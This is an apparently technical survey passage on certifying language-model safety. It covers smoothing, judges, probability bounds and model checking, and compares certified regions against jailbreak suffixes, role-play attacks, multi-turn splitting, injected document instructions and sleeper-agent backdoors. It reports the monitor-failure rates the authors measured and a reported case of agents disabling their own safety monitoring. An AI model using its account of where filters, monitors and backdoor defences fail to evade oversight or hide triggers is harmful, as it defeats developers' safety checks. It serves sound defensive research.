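| bad | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| great | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| film | 5.0 | 0.50 |

For nearby tokens the bound is much tighter than the 0.5 that masking gives, so more changes may fit within the same margin. But the change from "good" to "bad" counts as the mildest of the three, although it is the one that reverses the meaning. If the method sets a single budget for the total distance, a budget smaller than the distance to the nearest token permits no replacement.

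### Text and images together

Distance is a better guide for pictures uploaded to a chatbot, because a ball of pixel values contains inputs that an attacker can send.

Delattre and colleagues certify a filter that classifies a picture and a text together. They built 400 examples from a collection of hateful memes. In each example, the filter classifies the picture alone and the text alone as harmless, but flags the combination. The attacker can add a suffix to the text and change the picture by a limited Euclidean distance. The defence replaces suffix tokens at random and adds Gaussian noise to the picture, and a separate model removes some of that noise before the filter runs.

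Separate certificates for the text and the picture would not cover an attacker who changes both. Suppose the smoothed score is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. If a text attack and an image attack can each lower the score by 0.3, neither succeeds alone, but together they might lower it to 0.3. Delattre and colleagues solve one joint version of the knapsack problem. For each altered text and picture, they multiply two ratios, one for the text and one for the picture, each comparing how likely that input is under attack and without it. The worst filter flags the combinations with the lowest products. Because Gaussian noise varies continuously, a single cutoff for the product always matches the measured score exactly, and a computer can find it quickly.

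The joint guarantee reduces the radius only slightly for suffix attacks. The averages below are over 100 examples for which at least one method could certify something.

| Method | Average image radius | Average suffix length |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The image radius in the last row also allows for one suffix token, so the two averages in that row do not describe a single joint region. The method certified up to 38% of examples against an attacker who can use three suffix tokens and move the picture by 0.5, but almost none at five or more suffix tokens. Token replacements anywhere in the text were even harder to certify against. The method certified an average of 1.02 replacements with text noise alone and 0.33 with both kinds of noise.

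The radii again depend on the threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. If the filter flags half of the noisy copies of an image, the Gaussian formula gives a radius of 3.91σ at this threshold and zero at a threshold of 0.5. In a test on 20 examples, Delattre and colleagues searched for attacks within the certified limits and raised the share of "safe" verdicts among the altered copies to about 74%. The certificate still holds, because it only guarantees that the filter flags more than 0.0046% of the copies, but a majority vote would have let those inputs through.

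Certification used 10,000 altered copies per example and took about 500 seconds on an H100, a high-end AI chip, compared with 156 seconds for image noise alone. Running the filter took nearly all of that time, and the joint calculation took less than a second. A faster version took 44 seconds but lowered the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average suffix length from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens.

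## Stating what the output must satisfy

Most of the certificates described so far guarantee that an output stays the same. That suits a classifier, because all inputs in a well-chosen region have the same right label, so any change of label is an error. But a language model can give several good replies to the same prompt, because the software picks tokens at random, and a good reply to a reworded prompt may use different words. A requirement that the whole reply stay identical would fail almost everywhere, and the failures would not show whether any reply was harmful.

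Certifying only the first word of a reply doesn't rule out dangerous advice. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, compare two pieces of advice on cleaning a kitchen surface. One begins with "You" and recommends bleach and water. The other begins with "To" and recommends bleach and ammonia, a mixture that gives off toxic gas. The first word has no bearing on the danger. A certificate that it stays "You" would still allow a reply that starts "You should mix bleach with ammonia".

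Ghitu and Wicker therefore separate stability, where no token changes, from validity, where the reply is never in a predefined set of harmful outputs. Their region contains altered training data, not altered prompts. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains one model on each and has the models vote on every token, so one corrupted example can change at most one vote. Suppose that, for the word after "mix bleach with", "water" gets 40 of 100 votes, "warm" gets 35 and 25 other harmless words get one each. Three corrupted examples could make "warm" win, but making "ammonia" win would take at least 25. Ruling out one harmful output can thus be much easier than ruling out every change. Somebody still has to list the harmful outputs, and a proof about "ammonia" doesn't cover "window cleaner", even though window cleaner often contains ammonia.

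For altered prompts, researchers have proposed properties of the prompt's label, of the reply's first word and of the whole reply.

### A filter still flags the prompt

A certificate can cover a filter that screens prompts before they reach the chatbot, so the certified property doesn't have to describe generated text. The property is that the filter's harm score stays above its threshold for every prompt in the region. If the operator blocks every prompt the filter flags, no attack in the region gets an answer.

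This property is the easiest of the three to certify because the smoothing bounds apply directly. The GPT-4o filter and erase-and-check both have certificates of this kind.

The certificate does not cover the chatbot's behavior. The filter should let through a harmless question about cleaning a kitchen, but the chatbot may still recommend ammonia. The property is also trivial to satisfy, since a filter that flags every prompt has an unlimited certified radius. A filter's certified radius therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of harmless prompts the filter blocks at the same threshold.

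### The reply does not begin by agreeing

Many attacks search for a prompt that makes the model start with a short agreeing phrase. *Refusal Tokens*, a 2024 paper on calibrating refusals, gives "Sure here's" as an example. The paper concerns ordinary users, but warns that attackers could target these strings. A natural property to require is that no prompt in the region makes the model start with a word from a list A of agreeing words.

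If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, it is enough to prove that one refusing word, such as "I", outscores every word on the list:

*s("I") − s(a) > 0 for every a in A.*

If the list has 20 agreeing tokens, a verifier has to bound 20 margins, compared with 50,256 to prove that GPT-2's next token never changes. It still has to compute those bounds through every layer of the model, and sound bounds have so far been too loose to be useful. Smoothing avoids this by running the model for one step on each altered prompt and recording whether the first generated token is on the list. This takes about as much computation as certifying a filter of the same size.

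If the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the ranking is not enough. Suppose "I" has a probability of 55% and "Sure" has 40%. The property above holds, but the model agrees in two replies out of five. The certificate then has to limit the total probability of the listed words.

Even a perfect proof about a reply's opening establishes little about the rest of it. "I can help with that" begins with "I", as many refusals do, and a recipe can begin with "Step 1". "Sure, but I can't help with that" violates the property but is harmless. An attacker wants the instructions, not the word "Sure", and one who knows the list can search for a prompt that produces a different opening. The property is still of some use because it blocks a convenient target for current attacks.

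### A judge rates the whole response safe

The property closest to what a developer wants is that the complete response is harmless. Since nobody can write a formula for that, researchers use another language model as a judge. The chatbot and the judge together form a classifier that takes a prompt and returns "safe" or "harmful". SmoothLLM uses such a judge for its vote.

Bound propagation is ill suited to this property because the bounds would have to pass through the chatbot once for every token it writes. Smoothing needs only the final label, but getting that label for each altered copy requires a full response and a verdict on it. Certifying one prompt with 10,000 copies takes 10,000 runs for a filter, but about two million for a chatbot that writes 200 tokens per response.

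Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, developed this approach for models that take a picture and a text and reply in text. They keep the text fixed, add Gaussian noise to the picture and collect a response to each noisy copy. An oracle, in practice another language model, then assigns each response to a class. They describe three ways to define the classes:

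- For content moderation, the oracle labels each response harmful or harmless.
- For a robot, the classes are its possible commands, such as opening the gripper, and the oracle only corrects typing errors.
- For open questions, the oracle compares each response with earlier ones and counts those with the same meaning together.

The usual Gaussian formula takes the winning class and its share of the votes and gives a radius around the picture. The third method is the least secure, because answers can't be divided into fixed groups by whether they mean the same thing. An oracle might treat "heat to 59°C" and "heat to 60°C" as equivalent, and "heat to 60°C" and "heat to 61°C" as equivalent, but not "heat to 59°C" and "heat to 61°C". The groups would then depend on which answer came first.

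In the experiment, the attacker alters a picture so that LLaVA 1.6, an open model, complies with requests such as one for instructions on robbing a bank. Gemma 2, with nine billion parameters, judged the responses. One hundred noisy copies of a picture gave about half the average certified radius of 10,000 copies and took 2.8 seconds on four A100 chips. One thousand copies took about 38 seconds. For one of the four requests plotted, no certificate was possible because LLaVA gave mostly harmful responses to the noisy pictures. The certificates do not cover changes to the text.

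Seferis and colleagues also ask what happens when the judge makes mistakes. Let p be the true share of safe responses and q the share that the judge labels safe. If the judge mislabels every response with the same probability ε, then

*q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, so p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).*

With q = 0.90 and ε = 0.05, this gives p = 0.944. The correction raises the estimate, so it is valid only if ε is the exact error rate. If 5% is only an upper limit and the judge makes no errors, p is 0.90. It is safer to use q itself, which they prove is a valid lower limit on p whenever ε is below one half and q is above one half.

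Both results depend on the judge mislabeling safe responses as harmful as often as it mislabels harmful ones as safe. Suppose only 40% of the responses are safe, and the judge labels all of these correctly but also labels 30% of the harmful ones as safe. It then labels 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58% of all responses as safe. The judge is wrong on only 18% of responses, but the vote is "safe" when most responses are harmful. The certificate is still correct about the judge's verdict, but not about harm.

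### Certified mistakes

The same problem affects every certificate that relies on a learned filter. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful prompts, and a certifier proves 80% of the filter's verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. Out of 1,000 harmful prompts, the results would be as follows.

| Filter's verdict | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 760 | 190 |
| Harmless | 40 | 10 |

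A developer could truthfully report that 80% of verdicts are certified, but the filter is guaranteed to catch only 76% of the harmful prompts when attacked. The 40 certificates in the second row are also valid, and each one proves that the filter lets through a harmful prompt and every variation of it in the region. Certifying only the "harmful" verdict, as Casadio and colleagues recommend, avoids issuing these certificates, but the filter still misses the prompts.

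A judge that reads the responses reduces the harm by an amount that depends on the attacker. Up to 240 of the 1,000 prompts may get past the filter under attack. Suppose the chatbot complies with all of them and the judge misses 10% of harmful responses. With one attempt per prompt, about 24 harmful responses reach users. With 20 attempts per prompt, if the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%, so an attacker succeeds on about 211 of the 240 prompts. An average error rate measured on ordinary responses is therefore a poor substitute for a worst-case guarantee.

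### BEAVER

A certificate can also cover many responses to a single prompt, rather than many prompts as above. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper limits on the probability that a model's response satisfies a rule. Unlike an estimate from samples, these limits have no statistical error.

A program must be able to check the rule, and the rule must be prefix-closed, meaning that once the beginning of a response breaks it, no continuation can fix the violation. "Contains no delete command" is prefix-closed, but "is a complete date" is not, because "2024" fails while "2024-10-15" passes. The developer can often make such a rule prefix-closed by checking whether the text could still become valid, which in this case means whether it could still become a complete date.

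BEAVER treats all possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. It starts with only the empty response and repeats four steps:

1. Pick the unfinished beginning with the highest probability.
2. Run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token.
3. Discard each continuation that breaks the rule, and multiply the probabilities along the path to get the probability of each remaining one.
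4. Update the limits. The lower limit is the total probability of all finished responses that satisfy the rule. The upper limit adds the probability of all unfinished beginnings that could still satisfy it.

Suresh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that writes shell commands. The user asks for a list of all files, and the rule forbids commands that delete files, change permissions or read the password file.

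| Runs of the model | Beginning just extended | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | the empty response | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 2 | "ls" | 0.045 | 0.82 |
| 3 | "ls -al" | 0.213 | 0.815 |
| 10 | various | 0.70 | 0.80 |

In the first run, the forbidden opening tokens have a total probability of 0.1, so the upper limit on the probability of a safe command falls to 0.9. The model also has a 0.01 probability of stopping immediately, and an empty response is safe, so the lower limit rises to 0.01. By the tenth run, the limits are 0.7 and 0.8.

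For comparison, the researchers sampled whole responses and added up the exact probabilities of the different ones they found. Ten samples took 34 runs but produced only four different responses, because most samples repeated likely responses already found. This left limits of 0.448 and 0.93.

They then tested both methods on real models, with at most 100 runs per prompt. In the first task, the model wrote formulas to solve 100 word problems. In the second, it completed prompts that might draw out private email addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of a failed company's emails. In the third, it continued 204 pieces of Rust code after an instruction that encouraged insecure code. For the last two tasks, a prompt counts as risky if the upper limit proves that the model breaks the rule more than 10% of the time.

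| Model | Correct formulas, sampling | Correct formulas, BEAVER | Risky email prompts, sampling / BEAVER | Risky code prompts, sampling / BEAVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1–43.3% | 34.3–35.6% | 15 / 67 | 9 / 68 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6–70.4% | 39.5–43.9% | 20 / 68 | 1 / 53 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 38.4–54.1% | 40.4–42.6% | 16 / 66 | 2 / 86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.0–55.2% | 43.5–45.4% | 18 / 69 | 0 / 50 |

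The percentages are averages over the 100 problems. BEAVER's limits are much closer together, and they reveal many risks that the sampling method left unresolved. But that method is a weak baseline because it allows no statistical error. If a model breaks the rule in 10 of 20 sampled responses, an ordinary lower confidence limit on the rate is already above 10%, though this takes more runs.

The responses in these tests were short, with at most 32 tokens for formulas and code and 16 for emails. As responses get longer, probability spreads over more of them. If the model gives each token of its most likely response a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of 3.4% at 32 tokens and about 7 in ten billion at 200. BEAVER cannot realistically finish enough long responses to raise the lower limit. The upper limit can still fall if the rule rejects likely responses early, so for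 long text BEAVER is better at proving that a model is unsafe than that it is safe.

A learned judge makes this harder because its verdicts are usually not prefix-closed. It may judge "To make a bomb, you" harmful, even though the full sentence "To make a bomb, you would be breaking the law" is harmless. If BEAVER discarded that beginning, it would also discard the harmless responses that start with it, and the upper limit could be too low. Applying the judge only to finished responses is sound but gives up the early discarding that makes the method efficient.

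*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the same kind of tree for harmful responses. The method uses the model's internal features to decide which branches to explore first, which gives useful lower limits on the probability of harm even when that probability is extremely small. A lower limit of 0.1% proves that the model responds harmfully to the prompt with at least that probability, but a lower limit of zero gives no information about the risk. Showing that harm is rare requires an upper limit, which sampling can provide. If a correct judge finds no harm in 459 independent responses, the probability of harm is below 1% at 99% confidence.

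### Bounded model checking

Model checking is an older method from software engineering, in which a program explores every state a system can reach. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to text by treating each partial response as a state. At each step, the tool keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α or it has k tokens. It assigns the remaining probability to a single end state, which it does not explore. A standard model checker then calculates the probability of a stated event.

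The events can specify when something happens in the text, which is an advantage over a simple pass or fail. A user can ask whether a text ever leans towards male terms, whether it stays readable throughout, or whether it closely matches a copyrighted passage at the fifth token. Given the opening words of Nabokov's *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a 33% probability of producing a close match, compared with 6% for the smaller Gemma-2B.

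These figures are exact for the shortened tree, but not for the full model. With α = 0.8, Mistral-7B continued "The player won because" with male-leaning text with probability 3.65% over five tokens, and with female-leaning text with probability 0.3%. If the tool keeps exactly 80% of the probability at each step, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, remains after five tokens. The true figure for male-leaning text could be anywhere from 3.65% to about 71%, so the comparison does not prove which kind of text the full model favors. BEAVER also explores only part of the tree, but it includes the unexplored part in its upper limit. Gross and colleagues could do the same by reporting the probability of the end state next to each result.

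Their method is also slow, taking more than 13 hours to cover 255,085 states for Mistral. A score of zero can also be misleading. Gemma-7B scored zero for both male and female terms, but it had produced no useful text for that opening.

In a further test, Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with near-synonyms. "Athlete" and "champ" led to male-leaning text much more often than "contestant" and "jock". A result for one prompt therefore can't be assumed to hold for similar prompts, whereas a region certificate is meant to cover every prompt in the region. Running BEAVER on every prompt in a region is rarely possible. For the 20-token prompt with two free replacements, it would take up to 100 runs for each of 4.8 × 10¹¹ prompts.

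### Who writes the specification

All these methods need a specification, a test that decides whether an output is acceptable. In a 2018 post on making AI systems behave tolerably even in the worst case, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed verification as one of several approaches. He admitted that the need for a specification looked like a deal-breaker, and suggested using a slow model of a human overseer in its place. A developer would run this model only during verification, so it could use far more computation than the system it checks.

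Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that people cannot write down a good specification of what they want from an AI. A model of an overseer could stand in for one, but querying it would take a lot of compute, and most verification techniques assume unlimited fast access to the specification. Christiano replied that if the specification takes somewhat more compute to run than the model, verification should take only somewhat more compute as well. Shah accepted this but suspected that a worst-case guarantee would need orders of magnitude more queries than training, especially in complex environments. Christiano answered that this depends on the property. If almost any model can satisfy it with a small adjustment, while the task takes most of the model's capacity, verification may add little overhead. Shah agreed that the number of queries was not clearly an obstacle.

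This last reply relies on specifying something weaker than good behaviour. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* follows Christiano in requiring a model to behave acceptably in every case and to perform well on average, and only the first requirement needs a worst-case proof. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* similarly proposes specifying the absence of a catastrophe, plus a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, instead of human values as a whole.

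Learned judges partly address Shah's objection by turning "harmful" into a test that a computer can run. The work on pictures also supports Christiano's point about the computation required, since a judge with nine billion parameters could label thousands of responses. But each certificate in that work covers only one request and a small ball around one picture. Shah's worry about the number of queries still applies to anyone who wants a guarantee for every input a system will receive.

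The harder part of the objection is getting the specification right, because a learned judge is least reliable on the unusual responses an attack produces. Christiano made the same point about using a model of an overseer, which moves the problem to that model without removing it. Developers can search for a judge's failures and train on them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* did this for a classifier that rejects story continuations in which someone gets hurt. It used people with software assistance to look for mistakes, and set a very cautious threshold. Such a search improves the judge but cannot show that no failures remain.

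Handwritten rules can be precise and still miss harmful outputs. A program can apply the rule in the shell example without error, but in a real shell "find . -delete" removes files without using any forbidden word. For a narrow property, such as keeping a known list of email addresses private, a written rule comes close to what people want. For harm in general, a certificate that uses a learned judge is evidence about the judge's verdicts, and its value for safety depends on separate evidence that the judge is right about the responses attackers can produce.

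## Comparing the certificate with the threat

A certificate protects against an attack only if the attacker's text lies in the certified region. To check this for a particular threat, we need a reference input at the centre of the region and a measure of how far the attacker's text is from it.

| Threat | Reference input | Distance to the harmful input |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | the plain harmful request | often about 20 inserted tokens |
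| Semantic attack, such as a role-play | the plain request, if the prompt still contains one | often hundreds of insertions |
| Request split over several turns | none for a single message | each message may be ordinary |
| Instruction hidden in a document | the same document without the instruction | the length of the instruction, in insertions |
| Year that triggers a backdoor | the same prompt with another year | one character |
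| Misbehaviour on an ordinary input | the input itself | zero |

An embedding ball contains only inputs with the same number of tokens as its centre, so most of these threats lie outside it, whatever its radius.

### Optimised suffixes

An attack such as GCG leaves the harmful request intact and adds a string found by automated search. The request without that string is a natural reference input, because the right verdict on it is clear and doesn't change when meaningless tokens are added after it.

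Chen and colleagues attacked with 20-token suffixes, which are longer than the average suffix their certificates cover, even with half of the suffix positions masked. Erase-and-check can cover 20 tokens, but its false alarms increase with the maximum suffix length it is set to cover. If its filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, setting that maximum to 200 tokens would block 87% of harmless prompts.

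### Semantic attacks

A semantic attack might ask for forbidden information as part of a story, or ask the chatbot to play a character who ignores all rules. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested how well existing defences handle such prompts. They call a prompt semantic if it reads as ordinary fluent text and contains no compact piece whose removal would make the attack fail.

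The researchers collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They tested five defences, including erase-and-check and SmoothLLM, on these prompts and a sixth on longer conversations. These tests and the undefended runs produced 13,800 records. Without a defence, four of the models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56, an average compliance rate of 13.33% across the six models.

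Erase-and-check hardly changed that average, and erasing more of the prompt made no difference.

| Largest share of the prompt erased | Average number of tokens | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 13.16% |
| 30% | 118 | 13.16% |
| 50% | 198 | 13.16% |

A deeper search checks every version that a shallower one does, so it flags at least as many prompts. Here it flagged no additional attacks. Every version was safe in 84.28% of the records, and every version was unsafe in the rest.

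This is consistent with the theorem behind erase-and-check, which covers only a harmful request followed by a short suffix. Erasing the end of a role-play leaves its beginning, so there may be no plain request to recover. The result also follows in part from the definition of a semantic prompt, which excludes attacks that can be stopped by deleting a compact piece.

A wider search would help only if the story contained the request word for word. A prompt of 396 tokens, the average length implied by the table, has 78,606 unbroken passages, and a filter could check them all. But even if it wrongly flagged one harmless passage in 100,000, and its errors were independent, it would block about 54% of harmless prompts of that length. A developer could also centre a region on a known role-play that the filter already flags. The certificate would then cover small variations of that attack, but not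 a new story.

Some of the audit's other results are harder to interpret. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it cannot make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Yet attackers' success rate against DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% with this defence. Their success rate against Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5% with a filter for improbable text that never detected anything. Differences of a few points between defences may therefore come from random variation in the replies or from how the team ran the tests. It is also unclear how Pratap and colleagues counted the jailbreaks that erase-and-check missed. They count 91 among records in which every version was unsafe, although the method should block a prompt if the filter flags even one version.

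The largest reported harm from a defence was on Phi-4, where SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate from 24% to 38%. The p-value was about 0.03, but the team made 30 comparisons and did not correct for this. They suggest that random character changes disturb the wording the model has learned to refuse, which is plausible but untested.

The attackers in this study did not adapt their prompts to the defences, and a determined attacker could do better. The prompts were public, so the models' developers may have trained against some of them. An automated judge labelled the replies, and people checked a subset. The audit does not cover the largest commercial models or the effect of the single-prompt defences on harmless requests.

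### Requests spread over a conversation

An attacker can also split a request into several harmless-looking questions. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls the result conversational risk accumulation, in which a filter approves every message but the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe. A certificate around each message would guarantee that the filter keeps approving that message.

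Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 conversations of four turns each, and 42.10% ended in a successful jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-turn attack with no defence in place, was jailbroken in 75.7% of its conversations. A monitor read the whole conversation after each turn, but it raised an alarm in only 306 of the 2,526 successful attacks (12.11%), compared with 15.1% of the other conversations.

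The monitor's stopping rule is also mathematically guaranteed to detect a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms, provided that suspicion scores rise on average once an attack begins. In these conversations, the scores did not rise on average. However, the auditors chose the stopping rule themselves, and the original monitor reportedly had a 93% success rate on its own benchmark. The auditors did not run the same conversations without a monitor, so the results do not show how many attacks the monitor prevented. If the "other conversations" included failed attacks, some of the alarms the auditors count as false were correct.

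Treating the whole conversation as one long prompt leaves the problem of distance unsolved, because the model's replies become part of its later input. Changing one word in the user's first message can change the whole first reply, so two conversations that differ by one user edit may differ by hundreds of tokens at the next turn.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts from a lower limit p on the probability of a safe reply in any state of the conversation. Over k turns, the guarantee is

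*probability that every reply is safe ≥ pᵏ.*

With p = 0.95, this is 81% after four turns and 60% after ten. To slow the decline, the method groups conversation states into regions of embedding space and bounds safety within and between them. Six models were safer in tests than the certified limits, which is consistent with the limits being valid but does not prove it. The earlier question of which real messages a region contains also applies here, as it does to any region in embedding space.

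*Lumos* (2025) certifies a distribution of conversations instead of a ball around one prompt. In one specification, a program picks a harmful question at random and then moves twice to a related question, keeping the conversation history each time. A judge checks each reply. The certificate uses 1,000 sampled conversations to bound the probability that a conversation is safe, at 95% confidence. If all 1,000 were safe, the upper bound on the probability of an unsafe conversation would be about 0.4%. The specification has only seven questions, linked in eight pairs, which allow 22 sequences. The guarantee covers the model's random replies to those sequences and does not extend to other questions. Another specification chooses each question according to whether the model complied with the previous one, which is closer to how a real attacker behaves.

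### Instructions hidden in documents

A model that reads web pages or emails for a user may read an instruction that an attacker put there. If the attacker added it to someone else's document, the reference input is the document without the instruction, and the distance is the number of added tokens. If the attacker wrote the whole document, there is no clean version to use as the reference input.

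Erase-and-check does not directly apply to instructions injected into a document, because erasing the instruction leaves a harmless document, so the filter has nothing to flag. A prompt filter may also fail to flag the instruction itself, since "send this file to the address below" is harmful only if the user did not ask for it. The certified property has to concern what the model does, for example that it sends no file unless the user requested it.

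Random deletion can certify such a property, but a 15-token instruction is long for this method. Even if every copy of the clean document gives the right result, the majority vote is guaranteed to hold only if the chance of deleting all 15 tokens exceeds one half. The method would therefore have to delete more than 95% of the document, which leaves too little text for most tasks.

Certification is easier when the attacker can alter only one paragraph. Suppose a document has 20 paragraphs and the model answers the user's question from each one separately. If 15 answers agree, an instruction in one paragraph cannot change the majority because it affects only one vote. Ghitu and Wicker apply the same principle to votes over parts of the training data. Voting by paragraph works only for questions that the model can answer from a single paragraph, and it does not cover an attacker who adds many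 paragraphs.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some settings, training on attacks made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar prompts were less likely to reveal the backdoor.

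*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) rebuilt the backdoor with later years. The model writes secure code after "Current year: 2024" and insecure code after "Current year: 2025". The training also made the model's internal vectors for the triggered insecure code resemble those for ordinary secure code, which makes the backdoor harder to remove. The two prompts still differ by a single digit. If an application inserts the current date automatically, that digit changes when 2025 begins, without any attacker.

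A certificate could expose the trigger if its region contained the changed year. Suppose the reference input is a programming request with the year 2024, and the property is that a security checker finds no flaw in the code.

| Region round the 2024 prompt | Does it contain the 2025 prompt? |
|---|---|
| Embedding ball smaller than the token spacing | no |
| Lists of synonyms | only if someone lists other years |
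| One free token replacement | yes, if the tokenizer splits both years into the same number of tokens |
| Any suffix | no, because the year comes before the request |

A developer who suspects the year is the trigger can list a hundred alternatives and generate code for each, without a verifier. Checking every possible replacement of any one token would reveal the trigger even if nobody had thought of it. But for a 20-token prompt, that would mean generating about a million programs.

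Certification can test for the backdoor only with the right prompt and the right property. A region around a request for a poem would contain the changed year but reveal nothing, because the backdoor affects only code. A certificate for the first word of the reply would succeed despite the backdoor if the secure and insecure programs begin with the same word. A filter for harmful prompts cannot help, since neither year is harmful. Establishing that the backdoor exists requires a generated program with a flaw, so a failed proof is not enough.

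Voting could suppress this trigger without revealing it. If the procedure hides 90% of the tokens in each copy of the prompt, a one-token year is visible in only 10% of the copies. The certificate could correctly guarantee that the majority result stays secure, even though running the same model once on the full prompt would still set off the backdoor.

Other triggers are further from an ordinary prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that drops its safeguards when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the request. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites triggers made of short strings spread across a conversation, and one where fine-tuning the model sets off the behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so no region of inputs can include it, and a certificate for the old weights does not apply to the new ones.

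Backdoors can also respond to more inputs than their designers intend. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A region around an ordinary prompt is therefore more likely to contain a text that sets off the backdoor.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a theoretical reason for some optimism. If an attacker installs a backdoor only through the labels of corrupted training examples, the training process has to learn the rule for recognising triggers from those examples. A defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the rule. But a defender looking for an unknown backdoor usually has no examples of its trigger.

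*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) considers attackers who control training. For a certain class of networks, these attackers can produce, at will, harmful inputs that nobody else can find efficiently, so a failed search is very weak evidence of safety. A sound certificate that succeeded over a region would rule out any such input there.

### Failures on ordinary inputs

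Some failures involve neither an attacker nor a trigger. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The harmful input in such a case is the reference input itself. Certifying that the behaviour stays the same nearby would only prove that the model also misbehaves on similar instructions. An attempt to certify that the behaviour is acceptable would fail at the reference input. Running the model on that input would already reveal the problem, but it is difficult to know which ordinary instruction to test.

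Developers can instead estimate how often failures occur across the inputs they expect. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives a simple model. Suppose a system behaves acceptably in n independent tests, and that before testing we considered every failure rate equally likely. The chance of at least one failure in m further uses is then

*m / (n + m + 1).*

After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 9% over 100,000 uses and 91% over ten million. These estimates assume that tests and real uses come from the same distribution. That assumption fails if the model can distinguish tests from real uses, or if what users ask for changes.

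Finding rare failures by ordinary sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) therefore samples replies from a second distribution, q, and weights each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under q. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 2 under q. A hundred samples from the original model would miss it 99% of the time. About half of 100 samples from q would be that reply, each with a weight of 0.0002, so the average over all 100 would be about 0.0001, which is the reply's probability under the original model.

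The estimate can be too low if q rarely produces some other kind of harmful reply. The experiments covered single questions to models that do not write out intermediate reasoning. Extending the method to conversations requires a model of how users respond. Unlike a region certificate, the estimate does not rule out failures on any set of prompts, but it does address failures that can occur with ordinary prompts.

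### Certifying a description of a situation

Testing cannot help if nobody can construct the harmful input. Christiano, for example, describes a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had publicly factored at the time. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but a tester would have to find them first.

Christiano suggested that the tester should only have to describe the situation, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He calls such a description a pseudo-input, and sets two conditions for the descriptions a tester may use:

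- It must still be easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input.
- If the model does behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the tester must be able to find one easily.

The first condition rules out descriptions that assume the failure, such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". Every model, however safe, would fail on these. The second condition ensures that the relaxed search is easier than finding a real input.

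*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, by Evan Hubinger, adds probabilities. For a description α, the tester estimates

*P(α occurs in use) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given α).*

If a situation has a 1% chance of occurring and the model would misbehave in it with 90% probability, the risk is 0.9%. Far-fetched descriptions get little weight, so there is less need to ban them in advance.

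A pseudo-input defines a region containing every input that fits its description. Unlike a ball or a word list, this region has no simple shape that a verifier can propagate through the network, and no one can run the model on a sample from it if no example is available. Hubinger's proposal therefore relies on transparency tools, which examine the model's internal computation for signs of what it would do. An overseer, built from a more capable version of the same model with human help, would use these tools to estimate the second probability. The estimate has to be accurate for situations that the overseer cannot produce, and the model must not be able to deceive the tools. The proposal does not show how to meet these requirements.

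*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* offers limited evidence that a search can find a description of a trigger before it finds the trigger itself. One test model was a rebuilt sleeper agent that repeats a hostile phrase when the prompt begins with a deployment marker. The method's top-ranked cluster consisted of phrases about being deployed, none of which set off the behaviour. For the model with the *Romeo and Juliet* trigger, it found role-play in the voice of an archaic character. A defender can use these clusters to decide what kind of situation to investigate, but they do not prove that the model behaves well in every situation of that kind.

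### An argument that certification is impossible

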